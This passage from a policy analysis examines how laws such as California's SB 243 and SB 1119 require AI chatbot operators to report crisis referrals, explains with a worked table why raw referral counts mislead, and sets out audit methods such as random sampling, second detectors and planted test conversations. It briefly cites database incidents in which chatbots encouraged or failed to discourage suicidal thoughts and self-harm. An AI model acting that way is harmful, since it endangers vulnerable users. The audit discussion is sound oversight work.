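Elsewhere, rules on reporting AI incidents are thin. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reviews them as of May 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. It places the same duty on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, but doesn't require authorities to combine or publish the reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to a few leading AI developers and cover events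 such as catastrophes and security breaches, so an ordinary case of a chatbot missing a user's crisis wouldn't count.

### What a referral count reveals

A count of crisis referrals combines correct notices with false alarms and leaves out everyone who should have received a notice but didn't. Two operators can therefore report the same number with very different results. Suppose each operator has a million users, of whom 1,500 are at risk, and shows each user at most one notice.

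| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk users who saw a notice | 1,425 | 750 |
| Other users who saw a notice | 9,985 | 10,660 |
| **Notices reported** | **11,410** | **11,410** |
| At-risk users missed | 75 | 750 |

Operator B misses ten times as many people, but the state would receive the same figure from both. An operator could also raise its count by showing more notices to people who aren't at risk.

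A very low count of notices can show that an operator is missing users at risk. If an operator with 1,500 users at risk reports 200 notices, it must have missed at least 1,300 of those users. To detect this, the state would need to know roughly how many users the operator has and how common suicidal thoughts are among them, and SB 243's report includes neither.

Even honest counts will be hard to compare because operators show notices differently. Claude.ai's banner can return after about two hours, while Gemini's panel stays on the screen for the rest of the conversation, so a conversation lasting several hours could produce several notices on Claude.ai and one on Gemini. Counting replies written by the model raises a similar problem. If each reply that recommended help counted as a referral, Gemini 3.7 Flash would have produced about 11 in a typical conversation in the test by Nepal and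 colleagues, and Claude Opus 5.5 about one.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents depends on how often people report problems, how many people use the product and how often it causes harm. They used a public database to count incidents in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Much of that increase must come from a few entries that each covered many people, such as one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A rise in crisis referrals could similarly mean more distress, more users or a lower threshold for referral.

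The count is still worth collecting, because a sudden fall might reveal a broken monitor. But it measures activity, and the state shouldn't treat it as evidence that people at risk are getting help. It would be much more useful if reported with the number of risky conversations without a referral in a random sample, and the sample's size.

### How to audit a sample of private chats

A fair audit has to include conversations that the monitor didn't flag, and the auditor has to choose them. The operator could give every conversation from a set period a random code and hand over the list of codes before it knows which ones the auditor will pick. That would stop the operator from quietly removing embarrassing conversations.

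Picking unflagged conversations purely at random would waste most of the readers' time. If each of Operator A's users has one conversation, its 75 misses are spread among 988,590 unflagged conversations, or about one in 13,000, so reading 30,000 would turn up two or three.

The auditor can do better by running a second detector over the unflagged conversations, preferably one that works differently from the operator's, and picking out the most suspicious 1%. Suppose those 9,886 conversations include 60 of the 75 misses. An auditor who read 1,000 of them at random would find about six misses, which gives an estimate of about 60 for the whole group. The detector can run inside the operator's systems, so nobody has to read the rest.

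The auditor would still need a random sample of the other 978,700 conversations, because both detectors may have missed the same people, but this sample can't prove much. If the auditor checks 1,000 conversations and finds no misses, the rule of three only shows that there are fewer than about 2,900 misses in all 978,700. Even if the auditor checked 30,000 and found none, the limit would be about 100, which is more than the 75 that Operator A actually missed.

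An auditor can reduce the uncertainty without exposing anyone by planting test conversations. The auditor creates test accounts, writes messages with a known level of risk and checks how the live system responds. If the monitor responds properly in all 300 independent tests, its failure rate on messages like those is probably below 1%. The accounts need an ordinary history before testing starts, or the operator might recognise them. Test conversations can't show how real users write, so they work best alongside a sample of real chats.

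To protect privacy, SB 1119 already lets an operator make auditors read chats on its premises and restrict what they copy or take away. The operator could also remove names and places before anyone reads a chat, and allow only totals to leave the premises. Clinicians should read the chats and record their own judgements before they see the monitor's scores.

Asking users for permission is the most respectful approach, but it has the same problem as the Ash audit, because people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Software can partly check for this difference by comparing the monitor's scores for the two groups, without anyone reading the chats of people who refused. Similar scores would make the sample more credible, but the comparison would also miss people whose risk the monitor can't detect.

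The auditor should also decide in advance what to do on finding someone who may still be in danger. Because names have been replaced with codes, the auditor can't contact that person. The operator can, if it keeps the key that links codes to accounts and the auditor sends it the person's code.
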